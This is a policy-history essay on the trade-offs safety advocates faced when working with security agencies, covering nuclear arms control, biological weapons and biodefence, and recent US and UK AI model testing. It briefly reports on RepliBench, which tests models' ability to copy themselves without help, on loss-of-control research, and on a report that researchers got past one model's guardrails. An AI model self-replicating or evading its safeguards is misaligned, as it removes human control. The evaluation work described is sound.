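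The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Few talks seem to have followed. After the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits and Washington had declined to hold a dialogue under the current conditions. In September, a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

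The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump wants an agreement that includes China. On 19 November he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for 80 minutes, and they announced a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". As of December, no negotiations on limits were under way. The association, which campaigns for disarmament, calls the summit a missed opportunity. That is a judgement, but the three leaders do not appear to have announced any concrete limit.

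American modernisation continues, and nothing in the bargain tied the spending to the treaty's survival. Republicans would argue that old warheads and factories needed attention with or without a treaty, and Obama agreed that some modernisation was necessary.

### The experts who invented arms control

In the cases so far, advocates seem to give up too much in exchange for military consent. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes a more hopeful kind of influence. He studies an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of how some part of the world works and whom governments accept as authorities on it. He argues that American experts created the idea of nuclear arms control and that it then spread to other governments, including the Soviet government.

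Before the late 1950s, most people who wanted fewer nuclear weapons wanted disarmament. The new experts, including the economist Thomas Schelling, thought two enemies could share an interest in making war less likely while both stayed armed. They thought the greatest danger came when each side feared that the other could destroy its missiles in a surprise attack. By this reasoning, missiles hidden in submarines could make everyone safer, and a defence against missiles could be dangerous because the side that had one might feel able to strike first.

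Much of this thinking came from the RAND Corporation, which the US Air Force funded. Scientists from the network joined Kennedy's government, and others met Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings that began in 1957. Soviet leaders were unconvinced at first. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits on missile defences in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting each to two missile defence sites.

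Adler argues that leaders listened to professors because nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Leaders had no experience to go on, so the professors' theories and models shaped what they expected. Leaders also have no experience of an AI system escaping human control on a large scale.

The evidence that the experts influenced Moscow is weaker than the evidence that they influenced Washington. The Soviet Union changed its position after years of these conversations, but by then the United States had also started to build its own missile defence, which gave Soviet leaders a separate reason to want a limit. Both the conversations and the American programme may have mattered. Adler adds that the community was several factions united against common rivals, so the experts didn't need to agree on everything to have an effect.

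Arms control advocates also made a concession, though a different kind from Obama's or Clinton's. They accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union would keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. By 1972, scientists who had wanted international control in 1946 were helping to decide which weapons were stabilising. Some had changed their minds, and the treaties they helped to write probably reduced the danger of war. An AI safety advocate who started out wanting a halt might similarly end up advising on which military AI systems are safest.

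### Pressure from the nuclear freeze

In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This proposal, the nuclear freeze, was simple enough to put on a ballot. Up to a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that November voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, after opponents had weakened it with amendments. The Senate did not pass one, and the freeze never took effect.

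The movement changed what the government did without making concessions to generals for their support. Ronald Reagan had come to office hostile to arms control. Under pressure from the campaign, his administration started talks with the Soviets sooner than it had planned and worked faster on its own proposals. In April 1982 Reagan told protesters "I'm with you" and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that sentence in Shenzhen in 2026.

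Earlier protests against fallout had a similar effect. President Eisenhower had other ideas about arms control, but public pressure in the United States and abroad pushed a halt to testing up his agenda. Kennedy's 1963 bargain with the Chiefs therefore depended on protesters outside the military, who made a test ban worth pursuing for a president. The safeguards then made it possible to ratify the ban.

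The campaign could bring about talks but not control their outcome. Reagan's proposals were designed to suit his own strategy. His first major treaty, signed with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987, abolished a class of missiles. Historians still argue about how much protest, Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev each contributed to that result. The freeze campaign did not persuade Reagan to stop nuclear testing. The Soviet Union carried out no tests in 1986, while the United States carried out 14, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

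In 1983, pressure for arms control reversed the usual bargain in Congress, and the hawks had to make concessions. Reagan needed the votes of moderate Democrats for a new missile, the MX, and several of them agreed to support it in return for a more flexible position in the arms talks. The hawks needed to be seen to want arms control because the public wanted it. Congress later limited the MX to 50 missiles, half of what Reagan had asked for.

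### Would the weapons have come anyway?

The critics' case holds only if concessions to the military produced weapons that would not otherwise have been built. In 1963 that was mostly untrue of missiles and bombers. The United States was already in the middle of a build-up that ended with 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying 16 missiles each, and it had received the last of its 744 B-52 bombers in October 1962. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chiefs' safeguards didn't mention missiles or factories, presumably because nobody thought they needed protecting.

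The effect on testing is harder to judge, because it depends on what would have happened instead. Without any treaty, the laboratories would probably have tested at least as much, some of it in the open air, so arms control lost little from the promise of an "aggressive" programme. If the alternative was a ban on all tests, it lost a great deal. A complete ban was conceivable, since in early 1963 the two governments were arguing over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. But Kennedy doubted that he could get one through the Senate, and he had no deal with Moscow on one.

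The underground tests, conceded to win military support for one treaty, later weakened the next. They helped to produce Poseidon and Minuteman III, the first American missiles to carry several warheads that could each hit a different target. Once the armed forces had these missiles, the Chiefs didn't want to give them up, and SALT I did not limit them. This may be the best historical evidence for the critics, although the armed forces would have wanted such missiles in any case.

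A rough estimate of the premium for New START compares the $85 billion Obama promised the warhead programme over ten years with what it would otherwise have received. Congress gave the programme about $6.4 billion for 2010. At that level, the next ten years would have cost $64 billion, so the premium was about $21 billion. But the Congressional Research Service found that the budget had grown by an average of 5.2% a year from 1997 to 2008. If that growth had resumed, the ten years would have cost about $85 billion anyway, and there would have been no premium.

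The truth is probably somewhere in between. Growth had stalled shortly before 2010, so the higher baseline is too generous to Obama. Part of the earlier growth was also a payment, because Clinton had promised the laboratories a well-funded programme to win support for the test ban. After two or three such bargains, it is very hard to work out what an agency would have received without them.

Some of these concessions were temporary. In 1976 President Ford scaled back the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests, which had become expensive and pointless, and in 1993 Congress banned spending on it. The promise of continuous underground testing ended when testing halted in 1992. The laboratories still exist, because they have staff, buildings and home-state senators. An advocate who has to offer a security agency something would do better to offer an activity than an institution, and to put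 in writing that the activity ends if the limit on AI ends.

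## What biological safety gained and paid for security backing

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, whatever the Soviet Union did. Most nuclear treaties have put ceilings on weapons that the armed forces kept, but this decision abolished a whole category of American weapons. It is one of the best examples for supporters of working with security agencies, because the defence secretary had asked for the review that led to it and an outside scientist had advised the White House.

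### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

Matthew Meselson was a Harvard biologist already famous for an experiment on how DNA copies itself. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) credits him with encouraging more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons. He also knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard, and they met by chance at an airport. According to the National Security Archive, Meselson gave Kissinger studies arguing that biological weapons were very risky and of little use to the United States.

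Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, also wrote to Kissinger that August about a day-long meeting of 29 biologists, lawyers, disarmament experts and others.

Documents published by the State Department show that Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had already asked for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons. Kissinger recommended that Nixon order a study of the whole policy, and diplomats, military planners and the president's science advisers took part. Many of the doubts about germ weapons were practical. The weapons take days to work, wind and sunlight can ruin an attack, and a commander can't be sure who will fall ill. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some offensive research anyway, but Nixon did not side with them.

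"Limited use" needs qualifying, though. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale. It suggests that planners had another motive, the fear that poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it had little use for a cheap alternative and would have been less secure if other countries had one.

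Public anger mattered too. Opposition to the Vietnam War had increased criticism of the chemical and biological weapons programmes, and in 1968 a nerve gas test at the Army's Dugway site in Utah killed 3,000 sheep. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but the incident damaged the reputation of both programmes.

Because so many causes favored the same outcome, it is hard to say how much Meselson changed. His influence is easier to see in a smaller decision about toxins, the poisons that living things make, such as the one that causes botulism. Factories can sometimes make toxins without the organism. Nixon's announcement left their status unclear, and some officials wanted to treat them as chemical weapons and keep them. Meselson argued against this, and in February 1970 Nixon gave up toxins as well. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson with that decision, though it does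 so in the introduction to an interview with him.

### Did the military give up anything it wanted?

The same review covered chemical weapons, which the armed forces saw a use for, and there Nixon conceded much less to the same critics than he did on biological weapons. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and commanders thought a stock of nerve gas would deter the Soviet Union from using its own. Nixon promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the stockpile, and his administration maintained that tear gas and herbicides were still allowed.

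This is strong evidence that the alliance worked in 1969 mainly because the military had little to lose. It was still a considerable achievement, because armed forces often keep programmes they hardly need when someone's career depends on them and nobody has asked what they are for. Meselson gave officials who already had doubts a well-argued reason to act on them. AI safety advocates could look for a military system that many officers already distrust, but they shouldn't expect the same success with one that officers are eager to have.

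The decision also led to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused country may hold a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and during the 1980s Meselson, an expert whom governments trusted, found that explanation plausible. After the Cold War he went to Sverdlovsk with other researchers and showed that it was wrong, because most victims had been downwind of the plant. Inspectors might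 have settled the question years earlier.

In the 1990s diplomats tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. George W. Bush's administration rejected their draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would put American biodefence and commercial secrets at risk and still miss determined cheats. The security interests that had helped to create the ban therefore also helped to leave it without inspections.

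### What the anthrax letters paid for

Two months later somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. At least 30,000 people needed preventive antibiotics, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy.

Congress responded with funding. The figures in the table are from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007).

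| Financial year | All federal spending on biological threats | Part for the health department |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $1.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2002 | $5.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2003 | $5.6 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 2004 | $7.2 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 2005 | $9.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 2006 | $6.7 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 2007 | $6.2 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 2008 (requested) | $6.8 billion | $4.2 billion |

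The peak in 2005 includes about $2.5 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines that have almost no other customers. Although security arguments had raised the money, 57% of it over the eight years went to a civilian department, Health and Human Services, and 21% went to the Department of Defense. Less than 2% went toward preventing anyone from developing or using such weapons.

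In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) classed only $13.9 billion of the $78.8 billion in civilian biodefence funding from 2001 to the 2014 budget request as purely for biodefence. The other 82% went to programmes that also had wider aims, such as helping hospitals cope with a sudden rush of patients.

Sell and Watson sorted programmes by their stated goals, not by what the money bought. They put the biodefence research of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the main federal funder of research on infections, in the mixed category, though many microbiologists thought that programme was pulling their field towards the wrong germs.

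In 2005 more than 750 scientists wrote to the director of the National Institutes of Health about a shift in its grants toward germs likely to be used as bioweapons. By their count, the institute had awarded 33 grants mentioning these germs between 1996 and 2000, and 497 since 2001. Grants on other disease-causing microbes had fallen from 627 to 457, and those on the harmless microbes that laboratories use as models from 490 to 289. The letter gave these as drops of 27% and 41%, but it compared five years with about four, so the yearly drops were nearer 10% and 25%.

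Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute, defended biodefence research as also useful against natural infections, and sometimes it was. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* reports that BARDA, an agency Congress created in 2006 to develop emergency medicines, awarded $959 million for antibiotics between 2010 and 2019. Drug companies have largely neglected antibiotics because they earn little from them, so it is hard to think who else would have paid.

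### More laboratories, and a suspect inside one

Laboratories at biosafety level 3 handle germs such as anthrax, which can spread through the air and kill. Level 4 laboratories, where staff may work in sealed suits with their own air supply, handle germs such as Ebola. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found in 2007 that the number of level 4 laboratories had risen from 5 before the 2001 attacks to 15, including at least one still being planned. By 2008, 1,362 level 3 laboratories were registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight*.

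The GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) described agencies and universities each building these laboratories for their own purposes. Nobody had decided how many the country needed, and no federal body was responsible for assessing their combined risk. Accidents were rare, and most resulted from human error or failures of equipment or management. Parts of the oversight system relied on laboratories to monitor themselves and report their own incidents.

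Staff also posed a risk. In February 2010 the Justice Department formally concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had planned and carried out the anthrax attacks alone. Fort Detrick had housed much of the old weapons programme. Ivins killed himself in 2008, as the FBI was preparing to act, so no court tested the case. The government's summary, quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010), traced the spores to a batch Ivins had created and maintained. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove that link.

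If the FBI was right, the 2001 anthrax letters, the only deadly germ attack in modern American history, came from the country's own biodefence programme. The government responded by giving many more people access to the same kinds of germs. That was not necessarily a mistake, because a country without vaccines is also in danger. But someone should have compared the two risks before more laboratories were built, and according to the GAO nobody had.

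The parallel with AI is fairly close. Zelikow and colleagues would train dangerous models for defensive research, and someone would also have to watch the people who hold them.

### The smallpox campaign

In December 2002 President Bush announced that the United States would vaccinate people against smallpox, a disease that no longer existed outside laboratories. Vaccination would be compulsory for selected soldiers and voluntary for civilians. The plan was to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers within 30 days, then up to 10 million more health workers, police and firefighters. *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), by an Institute of Medicine committee of outside experts that the CDC had asked for advice, describes how the program departed from that plan.

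*Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States* reports that only 39,579 civilians had been vaccinated by the end of July 2004, about 8% of the first target. Five people volunteered for vaccination that August. The armed forces, which could order their members to be vaccinated, vaccinated more than 730,000 people.

The campaign was already failing before the health scare that is usually blamed for its failure. Even in its best weeks it reached only 3,000 to 5,000 people, and at that rate the first phase would have taken about two years. Then in late March 2003 three people, two of them civilians, died of heart attacks soon after vaccination. Later research found no more heart attacks than expected in a group of that size, but the vaccine did seem to cause heart inflammation in some people, and volunteers stayed away.

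In two surveys in late 2002, 61% and 73% of the health workers asked said they were willing to have the vaccine. But the government had no plan to compensate people injured by the vaccine until the end of April 2003, three months after the campaign began. It also never explained why it wanted to vaccinate so many people. Its own vaccine advisers had recommended a different approach, and officials explained only vaguely why they had not followed it.

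Secrecy made it almost impossible for an individual nurse to decide whether to accept the smallpox vaccine. Meltzer (2003), in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, calculated that a health worker should accept it only if the chance of an attack causing 1,000 initial cases was above 1 in 1,000 and the worker's own chance of meeting an infectious patient was above 1 in 100. Meltzer worked at the CDC, and his article came out after the campaign had stalled, so it didn't discourage anyone from being vaccinated. But health workers would have needed an estimate of the probability of an attack to apply his thresholds, and officials told them only that they had no sign of an imminent one.

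Many suspected the real reason was the coming war with Iraq, but the administration never formally made that link. In 2004 a Senate committee found that the intelligence on smallpox in Iraq had been weak.

The Institute of Medicine committee thought the CDC's usual openness "seemed constrained by unknown external influences". It concluded that the country needed a way to balance scientific evidence against national security while protecting the CDC's authority with doctors and the public. The committee also couldn't tell whether the campaign had made anyone safer, because nobody had systematically assessed how ready the country was for smallpox.

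The work also took staff and money from other work. The CDC had estimated a cost of $10 to $15 per vaccination, but associations of state and local health officials later put the average at more than $200. One local official told Congress that her agency had "cut other commitments" to take part. The federal government offered $100 million to help, but it came too late for her agency.

### Were Americans better protected?

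Supporters of working with security agencies predicted that the agencies' backing would pay for laboratories and disease monitoring that health officials couldn't get on their own, and it did. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that many of the roughly 2,000 such laboratories in the United States gained new equipment, new staff and round-the-clock service after 2001.

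It also predicted protection against natural outbreaks, and the record on that is mixed. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19* (Sharfstein and Lurie, 2023) traces the speed of the American COVID-19 vaccines partly to these investments. A 2006 law updating the 2002 bioterrorism law let the government pay companies to develop several vaccines at once. Yet the United States, which an international index ranked as the world's best-prepared country in 2019, lost more than a million people to the disease. Laboratories reported results through outdated computer systems, and health departments lacked the staff to trace contacts.

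Although Lurie ran federal preparedness under President Obama, she and Sharfstein describe preparedness offices with a closet full of expensive computers that couldn't exchange data, while the rest of the health department had its budget cut year after year. They think politicians bought emergency equipment on the assumption that a working health service existed to use it, but they do not think the new programmes caused the cuts.

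The displacement argument seems to hold where the total amount of money or time was fixed. Security money did push aside other work in a research institute's grants and a nurse's working week. There is much less evidence that ordinary public health would have received the billions if bioterrorism had not. Politicians had neglected public health before 2001, and they cut it again after the 2008 financial crisis.

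The new money didn't last either, at least for local health departments. Sell and Watson found that the 2014 budget request for state and local preparedness was 30% below the 2002 level, and the request for hospitals was 46% below the 2006 level. In *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*, Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020) found that the CDC's funding for this work kept falling until 2020, the year the pandemic arrived. The level 3 and level 4 laboratories remained, as the nuclear weapons laboratories had after the Cold War.

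### HIV as a security issue

HIV is a better test than germ weapons of what happens when advocates present a danger with no enemy behind it as a matter of national security. In January 2000 the UN Security Council held a meeting on the HIV epidemic in Africa. That April, after an intelligence report on infectious disease, President Clinton designated HIV/AIDS a threat to American security, according to lecture notes from the University of Pittsburgh.

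In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), international relations scholar Stefan Elbe asked whether treating the disease as a security threat was wise. He saw benefits. Heads of government who ignored a health ministry would listen to warnings about collapsing armies, and more money would follow. A security emergency might also help poor countries get around drug patents, because international trade rules make an exception for national security.

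Elbe objected that security language could move the response away from patients' groups and doctors and towards soldiers and intelligence officers, who have the power to override the rights of people with HIV. It could also change who gets treated. If AIDS matters because it weakens states, then soldiers and officials should get the drugs first, and people who contribute nothing to a state's strength can wait. Elbe did not reject the argument outright, but he wanted advocates to know its risks and to present the disease, not the people who had it, as the threat.

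The outcome was better than he feared. In 2003 President Bush announced an emergency plan for AIDS relief worth $15 billion over five years, which paid for treatment on a huge scale, mostly through civilian clinics and charities. The Defense Department had a small part, helping foreign armed forces with HIV. Evangelical Christians and AIDS activists also lobbied hard for the plan, and Bush presented it largely as a work of mercy, so the security argument doesn't deserve all the credit. It may have got HIV onto the agenda, and other allies may then have kept the programme civilian.

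### A false vaccination campaign in Pakistan

Elbe worried about what security agencies might do openly with health work, but in 2011 the CIA used such work as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad. It hoped to get DNA from children in a compound there and compare it with that of bin Laden's relatives. The scheme apparently produced no DNA. Newspapers revealed it in July 2011, two months after American forces killed bin Laden.

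The Pakistani Taliban had long called vaccination a foreign plot, and now they had evidence. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), by the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, measured the effect. It compared children old enough to have had their vaccines before the news with children born later, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 12% to 20% for each standard deviation (the typical gap between a district and the average) of extra support for those parties. The drop was therefore largest where people were most likely to hear and believe the Taliban's message.

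That comparison can't separate the effect of the CIA's deception from the effect of the propaganda that exploited it, though the propaganda would have had less material without the deception. The effect on polio is harder to establish. Militant leaders banned vaccination in parts of the tribal areas in 2012, and gunmen began killing vaccinators. But the ban was also a protest against American drone strikes, and recorded polio cases in Pakistan fell that year before climbing to about 300 in 2014.

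The deans of twelve American schools of public health complained to President Obama in January 2013 about the CIA's use of a vaccination programme in one of its operations. The White House replied in May 2014 that the agency had ended the practice the previous August. This was a clear concession, but the agency made it after the operation was over.

This harm differs from a diverted budget because most of the vaccinators who lost parents' trust had never agreed to work with the CIA and got nothing from it. An AI safety organisation that tests models in several countries could end up in the same position if an intelligence agency used one such test as cover, or if people believed it had.

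### Who wrote the rules on dangerous research?

After the anthrax letters, the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the publisher ABC-CLIO lists among the results of the biodefence drive. In late 2011 the board considered two studies in which scientists had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. It first asked the journals to leave out key details, then in March 2012 supported publishing revised versions.

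The same month, the government adopted its first policy on such research. It required federal agencies to review any work they funded on 15 dangerous germs and toxins if the work involved one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a germ spread more easily. A second policy in 2014 gave universities similar duties.

Accidents led to the next step. In the summer of 2014, the CDC discovered that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom near Washington. Scientists who had opposed the flu experiments cited these incidents to call for limits. That October, the White House paused federal funding for experiments that could make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. The pause ended in 2017, when the health department adopted a system of case-by-case review. In May 2024, the White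 House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later.

On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research in China, Iran and other countries of concern. Such research gives a germ new or stronger abilities. He also suspended it at home until his administration wrote a replacement policy. The administration had 120 days to do so and missed the deadline.

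Rules on synthetic DNA followed a similar path. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could in principle buy the pieces of a virus. To screen for this, companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Several large companies began screening voluntarily in 2009, and the health department published voluntary guidance a year later. Screening is much less useful if a buyer can go to a company that doesn't screen, or split an order between several that do.

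Officials worried that AI could help amateurs design germs, so President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI changed the incentives for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Under a framework the White House issued in 2024, scientists with federal grants would have to buy only from companies that screened. At first companies had to check sequences of 200 or more DNA letters, and later they would have to check sequences of 50 or more. President Trump's order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan that July still called for the same basic requirement, along with a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers.

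Biologists and biosecurity specialists worked out most of the details, and the White House science office and the health department wrote most of the policies. Security agencies did not lead any of this work. Because of fears of terrorism, these people got an advisory board and were listened to. The 2025 order owed more to China hawks and to populists who blamed COVID-19 on a Chinese laboratory and the American officials who had funded some of its work. These groups agreed with the biosecurity specialists on little beyond a secondary belief, that the government should restrict some experiments.

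Nearly all these rules rest on federal funding, so they don't bind a private company that pays for its own research. A new president can also withdraw them easily. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican and a leading China hawk, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require companies that sell DNA to screen orders. The Commerce Department would write the rules.

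## Government testing of AI models after security agencies took a larger part

The Commerce Department houses the US government's main office for testing AI models. Safety advocates wanted such an office partly to find out whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Security officials mostly want to know whether a model can help someone break into computers or build a weapon.

In 2025 the British and American testing institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA the deciding role in a new American testing process. Supporters of working with security agencies would expect official testing to survive under a government that dislikes regulation, and in the United States it has. They would also expect testing to cover loss of control as well as hacking, but it is much more doubtful that it does.

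### Two institutes drop "safety"

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce set up earlier that year with £100 million, and it is part of the science and technology department, not an intelligence agency. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would stay out of arguments about free speech and concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

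The institute continued its research on loss of control. Two months after the change, it published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need, such as obtaining money and computing power, to copy itself onto other computers without help. None of the five models tested seemed able to complete the whole process, though the best could do many parts of it. That July the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems under control.

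The American institute began at about the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's list of the institute's early work includes a joint test with the British institute and draft guidance for AI developers on managing risks. The American institute became CAISI on 3 June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*.

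One of the center's duties is now to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST. In March 2026 its chief of staff presented five focus areas (NIST, 2026): spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Loss of control is not on the list, unless "secure deployment" includes it. The NSA got its new role more than two months later, so that role can't have caused the omission.

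The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Congress had set aside roughly the same amount in 2024, so renaming the institute did not reduce its funding. The British institute employs more than 100 technical staff, while the American institute's staff remains very small.

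CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's own director has been filling in. Burns's removal is worrying for advocates who hope to influence testing by taking government jobs, because his expertise did not protect him.

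The British institute still studies loss of control, although it has "security" in its name. CAISI's name doesn't include the word, yet it appears to do much less work on the subject. So a security framing doesn't automatically displace work on loss of control. Steady political support and a large budget probably matter more, although comparing two countries with such different governments isn't enough to confirm this.

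### What Mythos changed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that turned out to be unusually good at hacking. The best public figures came from the British institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AppSec Adventures, 2026) summarises its results. One test used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to break into a system and retrieve something hidden there. Mythos completed the expert-level exercises 73% of the time, whereas no model could complete them before April 2025.

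The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Anthropic delayed its model's public release and shared a preview with about 150 organisations that could fix flaws in important software. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes the fear behind this decision, which is that such models find weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them.

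By early May, the administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A day later, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the department's AI institute since the Biden administration.

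CyberScoop reported that a draft executive order would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models for cybersecurity and national security concerns. Trump postponed the order hours before the planned signing because he didn't want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China. David Sacks reportedly led opposition to the draft. When the final version cut the period to 30 days, he called it a "game changer" because companies could now cooperate without delaying releases.

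In the advocacy coalition framework, shared measures help opponents learn from each other, and the Mythos results were one such measure. An official who doubts every argument about runaway AI can still see that the model completed a 32-step attack that earlier models did not.

### The order of 2 June, step by step

The text of the order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, never mentions Mythos. It sets up the following process:

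1. Within 30 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, form a clearinghouse with willing companies. It looks for software flaws, confirms them and coordinates the repairs.
2. Within 60 days, the same three agencies create a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
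3. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Department of Defense.
4. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, even while the model is still in development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
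5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
6. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model reaches trusted partners, not just before public release as news reports often said, so the government could see a model well before the public does. Access is subject to requirements on "use", but the order does not specify what the NSA may do with a powerful hacking model during those weeks. Such limits matter to the agency because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones.

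The order doesn't name CAISI. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is among those consulted on the design, but it isn't one of those the NSA director must consult before deciding which models are covered.

Companies that refuse to hand over a model can still be assessed. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected to this in a post that Breaking Defense quotes: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He also objected that developers can't see or contest the benchmark. Many safety advocates would make a similar complaint about secrecy, although most of them would like the process to be compulsory.

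The clause against licensing rules out a measure that many safety advocates consider essential, but the government still has power over AI companies. Soon after the order, the administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest models. It cited national security concerns, which Anthropic said were unspecified. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials that researchers had got past the guardrails of one of the models, Fable 5.

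The administration did not publish the standard it had applied, so outsiders could not judge whether the decision was justified or whether a similar model from another company would get the same treatment.

### A framework that stayed secret

The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month earlier, Tucker (2026) had reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the process were confidential.

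The public therefore cannot establish whether the framework measures anything besides hacking. The order requires only a cyber benchmark. The three agencies that run the process could have added tests for biological weapons or loss of control, but none of them specialises in either.

Campaigners tried to get the text of the White House AI framework released. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies by early September (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Days later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They wrote about a week before the separate letter in which 20 organisations asked the Senate for mandatory, transparent tests.

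The lawsuit led to an agreement in September, but the White House's cyber office later sent a letter declining to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The framework is easier to keep secret because it is voluntary. Federal agencies normally have to seek public comment on a binding regulation, but not on an agreement that companies can decline. Opponents of regulation insisted on a voluntary system to protect companies from the government, and this also let the government avoid explaining itself to the public.

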